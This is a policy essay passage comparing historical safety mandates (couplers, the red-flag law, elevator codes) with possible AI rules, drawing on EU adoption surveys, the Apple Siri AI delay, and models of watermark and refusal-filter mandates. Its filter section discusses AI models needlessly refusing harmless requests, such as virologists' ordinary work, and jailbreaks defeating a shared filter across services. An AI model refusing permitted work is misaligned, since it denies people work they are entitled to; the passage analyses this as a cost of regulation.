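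Wheeler's advice is still useful for drafting rules, since the coupler rule required a result and left the design open. It is less useful for catastrophic misuse of AI, because a regulator who waited to see the effects would act only after the disaster. He also assumed that thinking machines were not on the horizon, which is no longer a safe basis for policy.

AEI's example is the rule that a man with a red flag had to walk ahead of every early car, which delayed the gains from faster travel. Parliament passed the British rule in 1865 for steam traction engines that weighed up to 14 tons, and Karl Benz didn't patent his petrol car until 1886. The same Act capped speeds at four miles per hour on open roads and two in towns. Parliament raised the limit to 14 miles per hour in 1896, so the rules held back petrol cars in Britain for about ten years, when carmakers everywhere were still building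 them in small numbers.

The red-flag law is also a poor comparison for a safeguard mandate because it took away speed, the main reason to buy a car. An airbag leaves the car as fast as before. A closer AI equivalent of the red-flag law would be a rule that a person must approve every answer an AI system gives. The law's lasting fault was a definition that treated a 14-ton engine and a one-ton car alike, which scheduled revision could have fixed.

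CEPA says regulators of steam and electricity waited until the dangers of particular uses became visible. That is roughly true of American steamboats, which were in commercial service by 1807 but had no federal safety law until 1838. But in April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Waiting makes sense if early accidents are small enough to learn from, but people who worry about AI-assisted weapons doubt they would be.

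Hoover's comparison is about refusing a technology altogether, which is different from requiring safety equipment. The American freight fleet roughly doubled between 1889 and 1910, while Congress was requiring such equipment.

Meat inspection is better evidence for the trust argument. American packers opposed federal inspection until Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* frightened their customers. The largest packers then backed the Meat Inspection Act of 1906 to win those customers back. They also secured taxpayer funding for the inspectors, while the remaining costs burdened smaller competitors more. The law therefore reassured buyers and probably helped the leading firms.

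CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* draws on the early internet and social media. Its most useful lesson is about incident reports. Many companies joined a federal programme for sharing information about cyber threats, but few shared anything useful. Aviation did better by having companies send reports to MITRE, a research organisation, which circulates them anonymously. CSIS argues from this contrast that voluntary efforts shouldn't rule out binding requirements, but the aviation system is a partnership, so it better supports protecting companies that report. Anonymity would also be harder to keep in AI, because there are only about five frontier labs and readers could often guess which one had the accident.

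### What European businesses report

Eurostat asks firms that have considered AI and don't use it why not. The 2025 answers appear in AI Council at BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. Among those firms, 70% cited a lack of expertise, 54% unclear legal consequences, 53% data protection and 18% that AI was not useful to them. The percentages look different when converted to shares of all firms with at least ten employees:

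| Firms in the EU, 2025 | Out of every 100 |
|---|---|
| Use AI | 20 |
| Considered AI but don't use it | 11 |
| of these, cite a lack of expertise | 8 |
| of these, cite unclear legal consequences | 6 |
| of these, cite data protection | 6 |
| of these, say AI is not useful to them | 2 |
| Have never considered AI | 69 |

If every firm that cited unclear legal consequences had adopted AI once the law became clear, the share using it would have risen from 20% to about 26%. The real gain would have been smaller, because firms could give several reasons and most also lacked expertise. But a manager who assumes that AI is legally risky may never consider it, and Eurostat has no reasons from the 69% of firms that had not considered using AI.

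*Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that only about 2% of medium-sized and large firms consider AI useless, and takes this to mean that most see its value. But that percentage is a share of all such firms, most of which could not have given that answer. In the same data, 7.5% of medium-sized firms and 8.1% of large ones cited unclear legal consequences.

The survey also doesn't distinguish firms that don't understand a rule from firms that understand it but can't afford to comply, so answers that a rule is "unclear" don't show that it is strict. Guidance would help the first group, but the second needs a looser rule.

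AI adoption varies too much within the EU for a common law to explain the differences. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms used AI, compared with 5% of Romanian firms. Ipsos' *Making AI work for Europe* (2026) cites adoption rates of 62% in information and communication and 17% in manufacturing. The AI Act covered all of these firms and could still have lowered adoption everywhere, but only a comparison with similar firms outside the EU could show this.

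Legal uncertainty ranks higher in the October 2026 Eurobarometer poll of small, medium-sized and somewhat larger firms, reported by EUbusiness. Half of the firms named high investment costs as a barrier, 49% legal uncertainty and 48% a lack of expertise. The poll covered AI together with "algorithmic management", software that helps schedule or assess staff, which raises more questions of employment law than a program that drafts letters. This broad scope also helps explain why 42% of the firms counted as users. Almost half said they did not trust such systems with decisions about staff. This is the best survey evidence for the trust argument, but firms may distrust the tools because they work badly, and a certificate would not fix that.

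Other evidence suggests that a lack of skills slows adoption. According to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*, the OECD found in December 2025 that half of the small and medium-sized firms it surveyed called a skills shortage their main barrier. In the foreword to a study by Colajanni (2026), *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, the president of the European association of chambers of commerce lists skills, investment, data, infrastructure and organisational change as what firms need to benefit from AI. The list omits regulation, which chambers of commerce are usually quick to criticise.

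Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than how fast its capabilities improve. A hospital can subscribe to a model in a day, but it may need years to retrain staff, reorganise its records and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If so, a filter that the developer adds in an afternoon would hardly slow adoption. But Kapoor and colleagues also count regulation among the bottlenecks, giving the example of clinical trials, which would still take years even if AI found new drugs much faster. Rules about how hospitals or employers may use AI could therefore slow adoption far more than rules about safeguards inside the model.

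Their post announces a new research organisation that will study the thesis about pace. The evidence so far partly supports that thesis. People can start using AI quickly. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) reports that 44% of employed people in a European Central Bank survey used it at least weekly. Getting value from it takes longer. FORSEE's *Digital SMEs’ perspectives on the economic viability of AI* (2026) draws on interviews with 20 small digital firms in 12 EU countries, none of which said that AI had made it more profitable. All 20 already used AI, so the interviews can't explain why other firms don't.

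### Compliance costs and a delayed launch

The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet, so firms can't report what they cost. Most firms' current duties are light. A company whose staff use ChatGPT to write advertisements must tell them about risks such as invented facts, but the Act's main fines don't cover a failure to do so. Fines for many other breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but for a small firm the limit is whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a maximum of €60,000.

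The small firms that FORSEE interviewed already pay for testing, security, training and checking AI outputs, so a rule requiring those steps would add only the cost of whatever it required beyond what they do now. Small firms were also falling behind large ones in AI adoption before the high-risk rules applied. According to the website AI World, the gap grew from 24 percentage points in 2023 to 38 in 2025. Compliance with those rules can't have caused that growth, although the prospect of them might have contributed.

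Withheld products are easier to see than compliance costs. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU, and gave no date. An earlier set of Apple's AI features had also arrived late there, as Stan (2026) notes in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms give rivals equal access. Apple said the European Commission would have forced it to open users' data to other companies' assistants without essential protections, and had rejected its plan to phase in access over 18 months. Chan (2026) reports in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* that the Commission replied that nothing in the Act prevented the launch and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption.

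The dispute is about a competition law that Apple complained would weaken a safeguard, so it is poor evidence that safeguards delay products. Users in China also had to wait, according to *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (Chen, 2026). The dispute does suggest that a company may hold a product back from 27 countries when a rule makes it share access with competitors. How often that happens is unclear, since products that launch on time rarely make the news.

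### A rule for marking AI-generated pictures

A law could require every company that offers an image generator to embed a hidden mark in one published format, and require large platforms to read the mark and show a label. A viewer would see the label only if the generator marked the picture and the platform could read the mark. If half of AI pictures carry marks and platforms can read half of those marks, viewers see labels on a quarter of all AI pictures. If both shares are 90%, viewers see labels on 81%.

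Common formats matter because each extra one gives platforms more to read. If generators split evenly among six formats and a platform reads two, it misses two thirds of the marked pictures. Companies also gain little from marking pictures, and platforms from checking for marks, unless both do it. Railroads had the same coordination problem with couplers, so a deadline for both sides should speed up the adoption of marking considerably. Within about a year, nearly all pictures from large hosted generators should carry the mark.

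Many AI pictures would still go unlabeled. If 15% came from downloaded models that add no mark, and screenshots or editing removed the mark from 10% of the rest, viewers would see labels on at most 77% of AI pictures.

Requiring image generators to mark their pictures should have almost no effect on their adoption. A hidden mark costs almost nothing per picture and doesn't change how the picture looks, though a visible label might put off some advertisers.

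Mandating one watermark would probably slow the adoption of a better one, because no platform could read the new mark at first, just as a new railroad coupler would start with no other car to join. Early knuckle couplers had a slot for the old link, so they could connect to cars with the older couplers. A mandate could similarly let companies embed both the old and new watermarks for a few years and require platforms to add a reader for the new one.

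The prediction that a rule would speed the spread of marks would be wrong if marks spread no faster on covered platforms than on platforms in countries without a rule, although this comparison would be less clear if companies marked pictures worldwide. The prediction that a rule would do little to slow the use of AI generators would be wrong if use of covered generators fell by more than about 5% compared with similar ones elsewhere. The worry that a rule would delay better watermarks would be misplaced if platforms moved to one within a year or so without any change in the rule.

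### A rule that prescribes one refusal filter

Suppose a law requires every hosted model to run the same filter, which refuses requests that match patterns the regulator has approved. Companies could install it within weeks, so nearly every hosted service would have it. But if services with 90% of users already had some kind of filter, the law would extend filtering only to services with the other 10%. Attackers would look for those services, so the gain would matter more than its size suggests. However, a trick that defeated the filter on one service would defeat it on all of them, except where a company had added its own defences.

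A filter's effect on AI adoption depends on how often it refuses harmless requests. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and the filter stops 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 0.5% of the rest. Out of 10 million requests, it would stop 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and refuse about 50,000 harmless ones. Most users would rarely notice. A virologist whose ordinary work resembles a dangerous request might be refused every day and switch to a foreign or downloaded model. Use should fall among biologists and security researchers but barely change overall.

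A law requiring a particular filter would slow the adoption of newer filters most. Suppose engineers built one that stopped as many dangerous requests but wrongly refused only 0.1% of harmless ones. The law would let a company add the new filter but not remove the old one, which would still wrongly refuse 0.5%. Elevator codes blocked designs without a machine room in the same way. If a filter went out of date in a year and the regulator revised the rule every three years, as ASME does with its elevator code, companies would be running an outdated filter two years out of three.

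Resistance to jailbreaks might therefore keep improving while needless refusals did not. A regulator could test this by measuring both every six months, at covered companies and at similar companies abroad. The prediction would be wrong if needless refusals fell as fast at the covered companies as at the others. Steady use among virologists would disprove the prediction about the host. If attackers took no less time than before to break into many services, the worry about a shared weakness was exaggerated.

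### Choices in writing an AI mandate

A performance test would avoid most of the filter rule's problems. The regulator could require a safeguard to withstand a set number of hours of attack by expert teams, and cap the share of harmless requests the system refuses. Without the cap, a company could pass by refusing almost everything.

Lead time should depend more on the test than on the equipment, since companies can install a hosted safeguard almost at once. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A regulator would therefore do better to publish the test, try it on a few volunteer companies and then set the deadline. NHTSA did something similar with 200 trucks before its second antilock rule. Models that developers publish for download need the safeguard before release.

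Scheduled revision keeps a rule up to date, but if the rule expires unless the regulator renews it, opponents can end it by delaying the renewal. It would be safer to keep the old requirement in force until a new one replaces it, and to let companies meet it in the meantime with anything that passes the same test. Thresholds set in dollars or computing operations also need regular revision.

That second option is an equivalence route. Elevators have one, but it has little effect because many American authorities don't accept certificates issued under ASME's performance-based code. An AI version would need recognition in every state and a deadline for the regulator's answer. It would also need a way to stop companies from seeking out lenient assessors, perhaps by having the regulator assign the assessor.

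National uniformity matters most for content marks, which platforms in every state have to read, but it makes a rule's effect on adoption harder to measure. Researchers can tell that American codes delayed machine-room-less elevators largely by comparing the United States with Europe, which had different rules. If Congress imposed a single safeguard rule on every state, it could preserve some basis for comparison by letting a few companies try alternatives under supervision and publishing the results.
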